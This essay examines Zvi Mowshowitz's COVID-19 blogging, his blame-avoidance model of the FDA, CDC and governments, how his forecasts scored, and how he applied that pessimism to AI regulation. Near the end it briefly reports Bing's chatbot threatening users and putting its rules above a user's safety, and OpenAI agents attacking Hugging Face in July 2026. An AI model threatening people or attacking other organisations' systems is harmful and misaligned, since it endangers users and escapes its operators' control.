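# Zvi Mowshowitz's pessimism about institutional response to AI, drawn from COVID-19

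## What Mowshowitz concluded about institutions from COVID-19, 2020 to 2022

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer, game designer and former professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. He began writing about COVID-19 on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, in 2020. The posts became a weekly series that ran until February 2023 and also appeared on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and AI. In a typical post, he forecast US cases and deaths for the coming week, scored his previous forecast, and discussed news about vaccines, masks, schools and treatments, often criticizing governments. His forecasts varied in accuracy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My vaccine crackpottery*, written around New Year 2021, counted him among the people who had done well with their early warnings. Mowshowitz judged that his warnings had been less late than most but "still too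 tentative and too late".

Two US agencies appear in nearly every post. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a test, drug or vaccine. During a declared emergency, it can issue an emergency use authorisation, which allows a product to be used before full approval. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease and issues public health guidance. Mowshowitz came to think that both agencies and most governments had failed in the same way and for the same reason, which was not a lack of scientific knowledge.

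### The model of May 2020

He gave the reason on 31 May 2020 in "Covid-19: My Current Model", a long list of opinions on transmission, masks, fatality rates and politics. Its claims about institutions are scattered, but together they form an argument.

Mowshowitz held that officials were looking for "the incantations that will move them away from being blameworthy" over the next week or two, rather than trying and failing to end the pandemic. A measure that brings benefits in three months, or that prevents a disaster, earns an official no credit within two weeks, while one that visibly goes wrong brings blame immediately. In March 2021 he concluded from this that anyone who wants sensible policy has to arrange for officials to be blamed for a bad decision within those two weeks.

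Mowshowitz's best-known phrase, "sacrifice to the gods", describes a burdensome act that someone performs to become less blameworthy, with no interest in whether it works. Whoever has made the proper sacrifices cannot be at fault for what follows. Mowshowitz went further and claimed that the act had better *not* work, because an efficient solution "would invalidate the whole operation". If the point is to display seriousness, the act has to be burdensome, and an easy fix would not serve. Defenders of the phrase on LessWrong tied it to the economist Robin Hanson's work on costly signalling, and argued that it was a testable claim about how people make decisions rather than an insult. Mowshowitz also offered a charitable reading, in which the public cannot handle nuance, so officials who start making exceptions wherever exceptions make sense will leave most people hopelessly lost.

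Mowshowitz did not use the phrase consistently, however. In a comment on *Covid 12/17*, his weekly post of 17 December 2020, a reader complained that he was now applying it to all spending on suppressing the virus, when elsewhere he had kept it for measures that did nothing. The complaint seems right. Some of that spending did reduce infections, so applying the phrase to all of it blurred the difference between useful and useless measures.

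Mowshowitz thought that nobody in charge simply did the effective thing and took the credit because "almost no one with the ability to model the physical world" still had power. To explain how this happened, he pointed readers to his earlier series on moral mazes, a term from the sociologist Robert Jackall's book about corporate managers. A moral maze is an organisation whose managers advance by handling appearances and blame rather than results. Each round of promotion favours managers who give all their attention to appearances over those who give some of it to the work, and after enough rounds the top managers have lost the habit of asking what is physically going on. On this view, replacing one official with another changes little. He allowed for exceptions, and remarked that some of the strongest were, ironically, corporations.

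Mowshowitz also concluded that people and governments act as a control system, tightening precautions when things look worse and relaxing them when things look better. He was explaining the behavior of R, the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. Cases grow when R is above one and shrink when it is below. In the United States under lockdown, R had settled just under one, which he found suspicious because nothing about a virus and a set of rules should make them balance. In his account, when cases rise, governments close things and people stay home until the numbers plausibly begin to fall, and the public will not support more beyond that point. When cases fall, pressure to reopen builds whatever the level of infection. New York was an exception for a while, with an R of about 0.73, which he credited to both immunity among people already infected and the memory of a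 terrible spring.

Formal reopening therefore does less than it appears to, because people have already decided how careful to be. Projections that hold behaviour fixed will go wrong, which was his complaint in March 2021 about CDC estimates of whether vaccination would outpace the new variants. People's adjustments also make the two-week horizon more damaging. An official who tightens restrictions when cases rise and loosens them when cases fall is safe from criticism at every step, while the country hovers around R = 1 for a year.

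### What readers made of it

In the post, Mowshowitz accuses the World Health Organization (WHO) of lying repeatedly about vital facts, and almost all government officials of joining in. He warned at the top that "This post is not making strong evidence-based arguments for these views". One reader asked for examples, and another asked whether he was sure that leaving out the evidence was the right decision. A third reader supplied two links to Twitter, which are thin support for a claim about almost all government officials.

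Mowshowitz also extended the post's verdict to "most other countries" without naming the exceptions. A reader familiar with Britain pointed out that primary schools there had reopened for only some year groups, with attendance optional, which did not fit his prediction that governments would force children back. The same reader doubted that the prediction would hold across fifty American states. Another asked whether the countries that had already reopened their schools had fared worse. Mowshowitz replied that he did not have that information, and added that "no one is systematically collecting data on anything and everything is confounded", partly by control systems. This answer also weakens his own position, because if behaviour adjusts too quickly for anyone to read a policy's effect from the case counts, nobody can use them to show that a policy was useless.

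One reader objected to the control system because feedback with a long delay tends to swing wildly rather than settle. People in a pandemic are reacting to infections that happened a week or two ago, so the reader asked why R would stay so close to one. Another reader answered that nobody needs an accurate estimate of R for this, because big numbers frighten people and small ones reassure them.

One reader expected the next pandemic to be worse and the country to be hardly better prepared. Mowshowitz replied that a deadlier version of the same virus would not obviously kill more people, especially if it killed children, because the reaction would be more aggressive. He thought it "very possible" that such a virus "gets squashed entirely". The reader was unconvinced, and guessed that a virus three times as bad would have produced the same federal response and a much bigger crisis. Mowshowitz's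 model has a very bleak reputation, but his reply shows a hopeful side to it. If the control system is real, frightening threats draw stronger responses than mild ones, even from institutions that care only about blame.

### Early signals: testing and Omicron

The weekly posts supply some of the evidence that the May post left out. Testing was his standard example of a government obstructing its own response. In From the New World's *How the Worst People in Society Bungled a Pandemic*, a podcast interview, one segment covers both the CDC "banning" tests and moral mazes. Two agencies were in fact responsible for the restrictions. The CDC made the official test kit and at first limited testing mostly to people with a link to China or to a known case. The FDA required other laboratories to obtain an emergency authorisation before using their own tests, and relaxed the rule only on 29 February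 2020. The official reasons were that a bad test sends infectious people home reassured and that kits were scarce. The worry about accuracy was fair, since even the CDC's own authorised kit turned out to have a faulty component. But because the rule had kept other tests out of use, there was nothing to replace that kit when it failed.

By December 2021, nearly two years later, the argument had moved to home tests. The FDA had authorised 13 companies to sell them over the counter in the United States, and many more were waiting. Biden administration officials said that large government purchases would have "capped the market" and discouraged new manufacturers. Mowshowitz answered in *Covid 12/16* that supply would grow if the government bought tests at good prices and stopped forbidding ones that Europeans used every day. The officials' reason is a possibly mistaken economic argument, and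 it does not look much like blame avoidance. Plain regulatory caution explains the testing record about as well as the more elaborate theory.

The Omicron variant was an unusual case because governments moved fast. Scientists in southern Africa reported it in late November 2021, and Mowshowitz wrote about it on 26 November, while governments were still imposing travel bans. He thought a ban was an excellent way to buy time, and praised Britain and Israel for going first. But he also thought governments liked bans for the wrong reason, which was that they "feel like Doing Something" and failing to impose them invites blame. He inferred this from the bans' design. In his view, a ban meant to keep the variant out would have to cover everyone, including citizens, and every country that was not doing the same. The US ban, as the travel blog View from the Wing sarcastically noted, named eight African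 countries, exempted American citizens and began the following Monday.

President Biden presented the ban as a precaution until more information came in. The WHO asked countries to do a risk analysis before imposing travel curbs, and the epidemiologist in Harvard Gazette's *Keeping an eye on Omicron* (2021) thought restrictions unlikely to help. The Oxford ethicists Wilkinson and Pugh, in *Omicron*, argued instead that it was better to be safe and quick than sorry. Mowshowitz's position falls between these views. He estimated that countermeasures might delay Omicron's takeover by a week or two, which would help only if a government used the time to give boosters or stock up on treatments. Three days later, in *Omicron Variant Post #2*, he added that South Africa had done a heroic job of detection and was "being effectively punished" for it. He wanted rich countries to keep the bans and send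 money and other help.

Several governments reacted to Omicron within a day or so, on very little data. This does not support the simplest version of Mowshowitz's model, in which institutions ignore a warning until it is too late. It fits a narrower claim that institutions respond to whatever is most visible, with exemptions that undermine the response and no plan for using the time gained.

### Masks, surfaces and six feet

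In early 2020 US officials told the public not to buy masks, saying that healthy people would gain little from wearing them and that hospitals needed the supply. In April the CDC reversed itself, citing spread by people without symptoms. Mowshowitz's summary was "We lie to ban masks, then we try to mandate them", after which, he said, the authorities wondered why nobody trusted them. He estimated that cloth masks on both people in an encounter almost certainly cut the risk by 25%, and probably by 50% to 75%. The episode damaged trust, but it fits poorly with a theory about blame, because officials were trying to manage a physical shortage. They were wrong to choose their statements for the behaviour they hoped to produce, a separate accusation that Mowshowitz also makes in the May post.

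Surface cleaning fits his theory better. He accepted that early caution made sense, because the virus could survive on objects for some time and nobody knew how often people caught it that way. Months later he knew of no concrete example of infection from a surface, but the deep cleaning went on. Besides wasting effort, it led people who were afraid of a pizza box to go to a crowded grocery store instead. He admitted that he felt the urge to make such sacrifices too, and that he found it hard to write so bluntly in case something happened because he hadn't made one.

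Mowshowitz objected to how people used the six-foot distancing rule. The CDC based the figure on the range of larger respiratory droplets. He accepted that it was far better than nothing, and about right if the public needed a single number. But risk falls gradually with distance and builds up with time, and he saw people acting as if it stopped at six feet. Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, for example, debated on platforms exactly that far apart. He expected schools to do real harm by seating children six feet apart in a closed room all day.

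The clearest example of blame avoidance in official language came in March 2021, in the CDC's guidance for vaccinated people. In the summary, the CDC said that the vaccines "may" give some protection against a variety of strains and that investigation was continuing. Mowshowitz read this as the wording of someone who wants to avoid blame both for claiming that a vaccine works and for failing to mention it. The CDC had reason to be careful, since the vaccines had shown reduced efficacy against one of the new strains. But he thought the evidence was already clear for the strain then taking over in the United States, and the hedge gave hesitant people a reason to wait. He called the rules themselves a reasonable compromise.

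### Delay: the Pfizer vaccine and Paxlovid

Pfizer applied for authorisation of its COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it 21 days later, on 11 December. About 3,000 Americans were dying each day, and Britain had authorised the same vaccine more than a week before. *One step away* (2020), from the conservative commentary site Hot Air, reported a claim by Marty Makary of Johns Hopkins that his research team could have reviewed the data in a matter of hours. It also reported the FDA's reply that it was the only regulator in the world that did not just look at the company's tables, and that its staff had worked almost round the clock through thousands of pages of trial and manufacturing data.

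Aaronson argued that by early 2021 distribution had replaced the supply of doses as the bottleneck, and that authorisation a month or two sooner would have given the country time to fix the distribution problems. He was responding to a common defence of the wait, that manufacturing rather than regulation limited the pace of vaccination.

Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill, drew Mowshowitz's angriest writing on delay. Pfizer announced on 5 November 2021 that the drug cut hospitalisation and death by 89% in high-risk patients. It had stopped the trial early because continuing to give people a placebo would have been unethical. According to Astral Codex Ten's *When Will The FDA Approve Paxlovid*, the company made that decision "in consultation with" the FDA and applied for authorisation on 16 November. The FDA granted it on 22 December, 47 days after the results and 36 after the application.

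Marginal Revolution's *The Paxlovid Paradox* (2021) reprinted his nine-step account of why patients could not get the drug. In his account, doctors could not prescribe Paxlovid because nobody had proved it safe and effective, and Pfizer could not go on testing it because the evidence for it was too good. Patients who would have joined the trial therefore got nothing, but "our treatment of them is now 'ethical.'" People would later complain that the trial had been too small. The list ends with "FDA Delenda Est", after Cato's line that Carthage must be destroyed. In *Covid 11/11*, where the list first appeared, he proposed that nobody be allowed to halt a trial for excessive success until the regulator has approved the drug.

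A reader of that post disputed the argument in detail. The reader pointed out that no law forbids a company to continue a trial after a strong interim result. Companies stop because continuing costs money and because stopping lets them apply for approval earlier, which gets the drug to everyone sooner. The reader also found the complaint incoherent, since Mowshowitz faulted the FDA for being slow and then faulted the trial for ending before it had gathered more data. The reader seems to be correct about both the law and speed. Mowshowitz's rule would work only if the FDA approved the drug immediately on interim data, which is what he wanted, but then his objection is to the length of the review and there is no paradox about ethics.

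Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, put the chance that Paxlovid would be approved by March at 92%, and Mowshowitz suggested that a market price above 95% should count as a temporary authorisation. But an approval decision covers more than whether the drug works. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The FDA And Paxlovid* gave the example of ranitidine, a medicine some fairly healthy people took every day, which turned out to contain small amounts of a carcinogen. Reviewers look for gaps in a company's understanding of its own manufacturing, and that takes time. Paxlovid also contains ritonavir, which interacts badly with many common drugs, so somebody had to work out who should not take it.

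The cost of the 36 days can be estimated roughly. Mowshowitz's post of 16 December gives 8,813 US deaths and 747,000 new cases for the week, or about 1,260 deaths a day. At that rate some 45,000 people died between application and authorisation. There would be enough Paxlovid by the end of the year for 200,000 patients, which was less than two days' worth of diagnosed cases. Dividing deaths by cases gives a crude risk of death of 1.2% per case. Suppose that every one of those courses had gone to an American patient at average risk before 22 December, and that the drug cut deaths by the 88% reported in the final results for hospitalisation and death together:

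200,000 × 0.012 × 0.88 ≈ 2,100 deaths averted

That is under 5% of the 45,000. Mowshowitz wanted the elderly to go first. If the patients had been at four times the average risk, the figure would be about 8,400, a little under a fifth of the 45,000.

Both numbers are upper bounds, because Pfizer did not have 200,000 courses ready in mid-November, and the courses that nobody took in December were still available to patients in January. Ian Fellows, another contributor to the Astral Codex Ten discussion, concluded that if demand exceeded supply at any point soon after approval, the delay caused almost no deaths, because the same number of pills would reach the same number of people. Mowshowitz had conceded most of this by 18 November. He wrote that as long as patients would use every course Pfizer could make, the delay would not cause extra deaths unless doubt about approval had also slowed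 manufacturing, which he was sure it had.

His remaining arguments concern production and practice. Nobody knows how much faster Pfizer would have built capacity with an early authorisation. The argument from practice looks stronger in hindsight. By May 2022 there was enough Paxlovid for everyone eligible, and he was asking why the country was failing to get it to patients. Many patients had never heard of it, and some doctors refused to prescribe it even when asked.

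## How well his COVID forecasts held up

Mowshowitz attached probabilities to some of his views, so readers can check them. In late April 2020 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who now writes Astral Codex Ten, published odds on twenty questions about the rest of the year, most of them about the pandemic. Mowshowitz answered with his own numbers two days later and revisited them on 31 May in "Covid-19: My Current Model". Alexander judged how each question had turned out in "Mantic Monday", published in February 2021.

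### The scored forecasts

A Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Three of the questions bear directly on how well institutions would cope:

| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Alexander | Mowshowitz |
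|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300,000 US deaths | No, about 353,000 | 50%: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | 30%: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| A vaccine approved and given to 10,000 people in a rich country | Yes | 50%: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 40%: (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| A scientific consensus that hydroxychloroquine works | No | 20%: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 15%: (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 |
| Average | | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Mowshowitz scores slightly better. His extra pessimism made his forecast more accurate on deaths and less accurate on the vaccine. By 31 May he had moved his probability for the vaccine back to 50% and lowered the one for hydroxychloroquine to 10%, which improves his average score to 0.12.

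But three questions are very few. The May post gives clear figures from both men for 18 of the 20 questions. Mowshowitz averages 0.20 on those and Alexander 0.24, so neither did much better than coin-flipping. Alexander used a different scoring rule and also ranked Mowshowitz ahead, with himself below the coin-flipping level and Mowshowitz barely above it after a late change to the rules. Alexander acknowledged that the difference could be luck but did not believe it was, because Mowshowitz had been a professional trader and sports gambler.

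Mowshowitz also had the advantage of seeing Alexander's answers first. His numbers were the prices at which he would stop betting against Alexander, rather than his exact probability estimates, so when he "sold to 30%", his private estimate might have been 20%. He later said that this caution had improved his score, because his private views had been overconfident.

Mowshowitz's misses matter more for his theory than his average score. Four of the 18 questions account for about two thirds of his total penalty: whether the San Francisco Bay Area would stay locked down past 15 June, whether it would stay locked down until Election Day, whether a catastrophic second wave would come in the autumn, and whether Alexander would go back to the office. He gave the Election Day lockdown a 10% chance, and Alexander judged that it had happened, though the rules had eased and tightened in between. Mowshowitz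 had expected people and governments to give up on restrictions much sooner than they did. In February 2021, he called underestimating the control system his biggest mistake of the pandemic.

The hydroxychloroquine forecast was correct, but it is weak evidence for his view of institutions, because an open-minded scientific establishment would also have rejected a drug that did not work. He thought the drug was much more likely to work than to be accepted, and he won a bet with a reader, $30 against $10, that no consensus in its favour would form. The FDA had withdrawn its emergency authorisation in June 2020, and UpToDate, a reference site for doctors, advised against using the drug in hospital patients.

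### Reopening and herd immunity

Other claims in the May post had only loose numbers or none. Georgia and Texas had begun reopening about a month earlier, and Mowshowitz wrote that there had been no spike in cases, because the gyms and tattoo parlours that reopened had few customers. Both states had large outbreaks that summer, and a reader asked him to correct the post. His explanation could still be partly right, since people may have decided for themselves when to relax their precautions, whatever the governor allowed. But a month was too short to settle the matter, and elsewhere in the same post he expected "the spike from reopening" to show up in deaths by late June or July.

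He was also too hopeful about herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that each infected person infects fewer than one other. A common estimate was that 75% of people would have to be infected to reach it. Mowshowitz thought the true figure was probably closer to 25% in most places, because the people who take the most risks tend to catch the virus first and would also have spread it most, so their immunity prevents more transmission than immunity in the same number of random people would. One reader answered with antibody data from the 1968 influenza pandemic, in which 60% to 70% of people eventually showed signs of infection. Another replied that the waves of that pandemic lasted a year each, so some people may have lost their immunity in between.

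Partial herd immunity is real, but the 25% figure was too low. Mowshowitz had credited it with rescuing New York, but the share of tests there that came back positive rose from 1.2% in mid-October to 5.1% in the week before Christmas. By early December, a model he followed estimated that 19% of Americans had caught the virus, which he considered a minimum. About 2,700 people were dying each day, even though the country was still taking precautions.

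### Operation Warp Speed

In the post, Mowshowitz claimed that a country that cared would have a vaccine within a few months. "We don't, so we won't", he wrote. The prediction was literally correct, because the FDA did not authorise the Pfizer vaccine for another six months, but his explanation that the country did not care looks wrong in hindsight.

The US government had announced Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme, about two weeks before the post appeared. The programme paid companies to develop vaccines and to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Pfizer took an advance order but no development money. Under the blame-avoidance model, officials look only two weeks ahead and would not approve such early manufacturing, because somebody would have to explain the useless doses if the vaccine failed.

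In December 2020 Mowshowitz wrote that he could not picture another administration, of either party, moving as fast on vaccines, and that the vaccine effort might turn out to matter more than every other decision combined. He gave some of the credit to earlier work on speeding up the FDA. He also praised the head of the programme for taking the blame after promising the states too many doses. But he thought the refusal to buy extra doses might be the worst single decision of the previous four years, and he was appalled that millions of finished doses were sitting on Pfizer's shelves.

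A reader had told Mowshowitz in the spring that "no ability to plan" was an absurd description of almost any organisation, and Operation Warp Speed shows that the reader was right. The slow start to vaccine distribution does support a weaker claim, that governments plan rarely and unevenly. But Warp Speed was the most important American policy of the pandemic, so failing to account for it is a serious flaw in his model.

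### The English variant

Mowshowitz made his most prominent failed forecast on 24 December 2020, when a fast-spreading variant, later called Alpha, was being reported in southern England. He gave a 70% chance that it would cause a large new American wave, peaking between March and May, before vaccination could stop it. *Seeing the new COVID variant smoke*, published on another blog two days later, took most of its information from his post.

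The forecast depended on compound growth. Early reports had the variant 65% more infectious, and Mowshowitz assumed five days between one infection and the next. If the old virus was holding steady, the new one would multiply by

1.65^(7/5) ≈ 2.0 each week

Twenty weeks of doubling would take the country to mid-May and turn every imported case into about a million.

The wave Mowshowitz forecast did not come. In April 2021 the United States had 50,000 to 60,000 new cases a day, a quarter or a fifth of the winter level. He explained the miss in a note the following July. Alpha had turned out to be about 40% more infectious, which gives weekly growth of 1.4^(7/5) ≈ 1.6. At that rate, one case becomes about 12,000 after twenty weeks, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure. He had also assumed that vaccination would run at about President Biden's target of 100 million shots in 100 days, but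 it went faster. He suspected that he had underestimated the effect of the season, and that fear of the variant had made people more careful. He thought he should have put the probability at 40% to 50% instead of 70%. The 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49.

He was right that the variant spread more easily. Independent SAGE, a group of British scientists, shared his alarm and called the evidence strong that same month. His short-range forecasting was also good. For the week just ended he had predicted 2,850 deaths a day, and the figure was 2,677. He had a weaker case that the variant would cause a national disaster months later. One reader pointed out at the time that he had never estimated how many infections there would be without it. Forecasts then available had a large share of Americans immune by May or June anyway, which limited the damage the variant could do if it arrived late.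 Mowshowitz had again expected too little of both the people running the vaccination campaign and the public.

### The vaccine suspensions

On 11 March 2021 Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots and one death. The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2021) reported that eight other countries had also suspended it, and that the European and British regulators saw no indication of a link. A week later Mowshowitz harshly criticized the suspensions, arguing that vaccine recipients were having no more clots than would be expected anyway. He added that even if the vaccine had caused every clot, and every clot had been fatal, taking it would still be several orders of magnitude safer than going without it.

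His claim about the number of clots was true of clots in general, but he missed an unusual kind that was occurring far more often than expected. AFMPS's *Coronavirus*, a page from the Belgian medicines regulator, summarised the European safety review, which found 469 reports of clotting, fewer than expected in the general population. The review also found a small group of rare and dangerous cases, nine of them fatal and mostly in people under 55. In March, PolitiFact reported that a Norwegian medical team had already named the vaccine as the most likely cause in three health workers. By 8 April the European regulator had decided to list unusual clots with low platelets as a possible, very rare side effect, as Geddes reported in *What is the blood clotting disorder the AstraZeneca vaccine has been linked to?* (2021).

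His argument about relative risk is stronger, but it compares the vaccine with no vaccine. Denmark was comparing it with a different vaccine a little later. Stopping saves lives when

c > w × d

where c is the risk of dying from the vaccine, w is the number of weeks a person has to wait for another one, and d is the weekly risk of dying of COVID while unvaccinated. Denmark had few COVID deaths and plenty of alternatives, so w and d were both small, and its officials calculated that stopping was worthwhile. An expert in Health Desk's *European countries pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clotting* gave the same condition from the other side: without enough alternatives, a suspension would probably cause more severe disease and death.

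The LessWrong reader who raised the Danish calculation against Mowshowitz had not checked it thoroughly, though nothing in it looked obviously wrong. Another replied that Denmark's decision had contributed to suspensions across Europe, including in countries without its advantages. Both points seem fair. Mowshowitz was wrong to condemn all the countries together, because whether a suspension made sense depended on each country's vaccine supply and infection rate.

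The American case fits Mowshowitz's argument better. On 13 April the CDC and FDA recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. *An abundance of caution with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine* (Morris and Mukherjee, 2021) reported six clotting cases among 6.8 million recipients, with one death, or 0.15 deaths per million. COVID killed 4,873 Americans that week, or about 15 per million people. Assuming the vaccine prevents nearly all COVID deaths, waiting a week was therefore about a hundred times as dangerous for an average unvaccinated person as the known clots. But the risks varied between people, since COVID mostly killed the old and the clots appeared mostly in younger women, and more clotting cases might have come to light. Many Americans could also get another vaccine without waiting, and Mowshowitz noted that Johnson & Johnson supplied only a small part of the vaccination campaign.

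KFF Health News' *J&J Vaccine Gets More Negative Attention* described many experts as supporting a pause of a few days to give time to tell doctors how to treat the clots, but disagreeing about whether to prolong it. The CDC's advisory committee voted on 14 April to continue the pause, according to I.M. Matters' *Clot concerns with adenovirus COVID-19 vaccines, antibody treatment recommendations and data* (2021). Mowshowitz thought the pause absurd from the start, and argued that even someone who found the first day reasonable should have wanted the committee to resume vaccinating everyone except young women. He also thought the agencies could simply have added the clots to the list of side effects. *COVID-19 Vaccine Blood Clots* (2021), a specialist column on risk communication, similarly called pausing a "pretty bad option" and preferred informed consent. Blame avoidance explains the extension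 quite well, since it is easier to assign blame for a clot after a vaccination than for a COVID death after a cancelled appointment.

### Who was early

Some of Mowshowitz's authority comes from the belief that LessWrong writers saw the pandemic coming before everyone else. A critic later checked the dates and called this a myth. *The New York Times* reported on 2 February 2020 that experts thought a pandemic increasingly likely. On 25 February the CDC warned Americans that disruption to daily life might be severe, and San Francisco declared an emergency. The best-known LessWrong post telling readers to prepare came on 28 February. Mowshowitz's own series began on 2 March, and on 17 March he wrote that he had not expected things to be this bad.

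In his April post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020), Alexander argued that much of the media had mocked people who raised the alarm. Dozens of readers credited "Seeing the Smoke", a February essay urging people to prepare, with getting them ready in time, by its author's account. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, said that the community had persuaded him that Britain needed a different policy. This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the bloggers were ahead of the experts. David Manheim, a forecaster and biosecurity specialist from the same circles, admitted that he had not been forecasting on most of the specific pandemic questions until at least mid-March.

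The critic seems to have the stronger argument about dates, but Mowshowitz claimed little credit for his timing and described his own warnings as too late. The CDC's statement of 25 February is harder to square with his views. He held that the agency cared only about avoiding blame, yet it issued a blunt and unwelcome warning.

### The reaction that pessimists missed

In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), Sammy Martin argued more broadly that the pessimists had misjudged people. Martin's examples came from February and March. One LessWrong contributor had predicted 190 to 760 million deaths worldwide. Robin Hanson had doubted that governments could succeed by copying a few surface features of China's policy. British government advisers had been almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown. Countries from Germany to New Zealand then suppressed the virus with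 much milder measures than China's. European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and compliance in Britain was higher than expected.

Martin's explanation was that governments and individuals have a strong, short-lived aversion to immediate danger, which requires no foresight. He named it *Morituri Nolumus Mori*, "we who are about to die don't want to", after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel. He thought it mostly compatible with Mowshowitz's low opinion of governments, though he called "no ability to plan" an exaggeration outside America. Any planning adds to the effect, which is why some countries pushed R well below one while the United States stayed close to one. The reaction fades once the threat recedes, and Martin doubted that it would have been enough against a virus whose carriers each infected eight others.

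Martin acknowledged that some of the good news had another cause. Early data had suggested that 10% to 20% of infected people would need a hospital, but the real share was far lower. That helps explain why the highest death forecasts failed, but not why people obeyed lockdowns. Mowshowitz's worst-scoring forecasts fit Martin's account, since he too had expected restrictions to collapse. A LessWrong reader was less impressed that December, and argued that holding R near one with much of the economy shut for most of a year was close to the worst available outcome.

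Another reader thought the effect had worked only because staying at home protects the person who does it. On this view, people only had to notice that the hospitals were filling up, and did not need to care about strangers or trust the government. They should not be expected to react the same way to a danger they cannot reduce for themselves as individuals. The reader thought this also explained why most governments had done so little in January and February.

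## Carrying the lesson over to AI, 2023 to mid-2026

In mid-February 2023, Mowshowitz mentioned in his weekly COVID post that his browser tabs were all about Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was insulting and threatening its users. He had half-joked about switching to weekly AI posts, and his readers had taken the idea seriously. A week later, on 23 February, he ended the COVID series. He had forecast 2,625 deaths for the final week, and there were 2,396. He made no formal forecast for the next week. He wrote that, although it was "Not my desired first pick", he now had to look into the possibility that AI would destroy everything of value.

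In the last post, Mowshowitz was pessimistic about whether anyone had learned from the pandemic. The US agency that stockpiles vaccines had just reorganised, and he doubted that this would fix any of the problems that would make vaccines arrive too late in the next pandemic. But he also reported that Virginia's state government was using Metaculus forecasts in its decisions, and he hoped other states would do the same.

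Mowshowitz's AI newsletter began the same month. He kept the weekly format of his COVID posts and much of his low opinion of institutions, but he rarely explained how the COVID experience led to his pessimism about AI. By 2026, readers associated him with three expectations about how institutions would react to an AI incident. They would deny it, blame a wrong or superficial cause and leave the real one in place, or respond with poorly aimed regulation. His statements connect COVID to the third expectation much more clearly than to the other two.

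### Poorly aimed regulation

Mowshowitz applied the lesson to AI most clearly in *AI #3*, in early March 2023, after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner had called for regulation of AI systems. He was answering the suggestion that the public should push regulators to iterate until they got things right. "Remember Covid?" he asked. He thought the FDA had sabotaged the response and would have done less damage by closing its pandemic work altogether. He said all such agencies botch such things "systematically, universally and predictably", with no known way to fix them. He expected Congress to understand AI even less well than its usual subjects.

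This goes well beyond what the pandemic showed. Operation Warp Speed, which Mowshowitz himself had praised, refutes "universally". His claim that nobody had explained how to make a regulator learn from its mistakes was more defensible.

The lesson also changes when applied to AI. Mowshowitz objected to the FDA because it delayed things that would have saved lives. But he thinks advanced AI might kill everyone, so he has less reason to object to a regulator that delays it. In the same issue, he acknowledged that a person with his fears might actively want clumsy rules that stopped progress. He said he would welcome a pause in distributing AI systems because it would slow development and funding. He also spoke favorably of the European Union, though he accused it of trying to "ruin everything" with its AI Act. The Act's lead lawmakers wanted to classify systems that write complex text without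 human oversight as high-risk. He thought this could amount to a ban, since nobody can guarantee that a text predictor will never break European speech rules. He expected bad regulation to provide some time, but not to solve the problem.

In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview recorded in February 2024, Rob Wiblin raised warning shots, meaning incidents that do limited harm but show that a much larger harm is possible. Mowshowitz answered that governments in a crisis cannot design careful new programmes and instead reach for "very blunt things that are already on the table". He used this to defend campaigners for a pause in AI development, although he had not joined them and put the chance of a pause within six months at practically zero. He argued that if a frightening event came in, say, 2034, somebody would need to have already worked out how a pause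 would operate.

His example of a blunt measure was fiscal stimulus. He did not mention the pandemic, so any link to COVID is an inference, though a fairly easy one, since the Omicron travel bans were also blunt measures that governments already had available.

By 2025 Mowshowitz was giving a different reason for bad rules. In *AI #132 Part 2*, he accepted that comprehensive AI regulation would be a mistake if it targeted particular uses of AI. But he said that people worried about catastrophe were warning against that approach, while the venture capital firm a16z and its allies were advocating it. If he is right, lobbying explains badly targeted rules at least as well as officials' fear of blame does, and his argument does not obviously draw on COVID.

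### Denial and misattribution

Before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Mowshowitz does not seem to have cited COVID as his reason for expecting denial or misattribution. But some of his posts use the same reasoning about blame.

The closest passage on denial is again in *AI #3*, which recounts how Facebook studied whether its platform harmed users and found that it sometimes did. Critics condemned the company for experimenting on people, and also blamed it for the harm because it now knew about it. Mowshowitz concluded that no company would repeat the mistake of running such a study. He predicted that AI companies would fight transparency and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, "every step of the way", because nobody wants an outsider to find the racist part of their neural network.

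The prediction did badly. Eleven months later, in the 80,000 Hours interview, he listed "very large investments in interpretability" among the good news of 2023. He had partly hedged in the original post by allowing that a neglected field might be easier than it looked. But if fear of blame affected the companies as strongly as he believed, they should have been the last to fund this research.

The Facebook argument also suggests that his pessimism began before COVID and that the pandemic confirmed a theory he already held. He based the argument on "Asymmetric Justice", his name for condemning people for the harm they do without crediting them for the good, which he had written about in 2019. His essays on moral mazes also came before his COVID posts. In the same interview, he used them to warn people against joining AI companies to build a career, because the job would change what they cared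 about, though he thought OpenAI might be too new to have all the usual faults.

The closest material on misattribution concerns Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also called itself Sydney. It had told one user that its rules mattered more than not harming him, and had declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz wrote that people who said "AI safety" usually meant stopping a chatbot from saying something racist, because that led to hostile articles, congressional hearings and firings. On this account, companies work on whatever they will be blamed for, as he had argued institutions did during COVID. Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day, and by stopping the chatbot from discussing itself. These limits made the strangest conversations rarer but did not change whatever had caused them.

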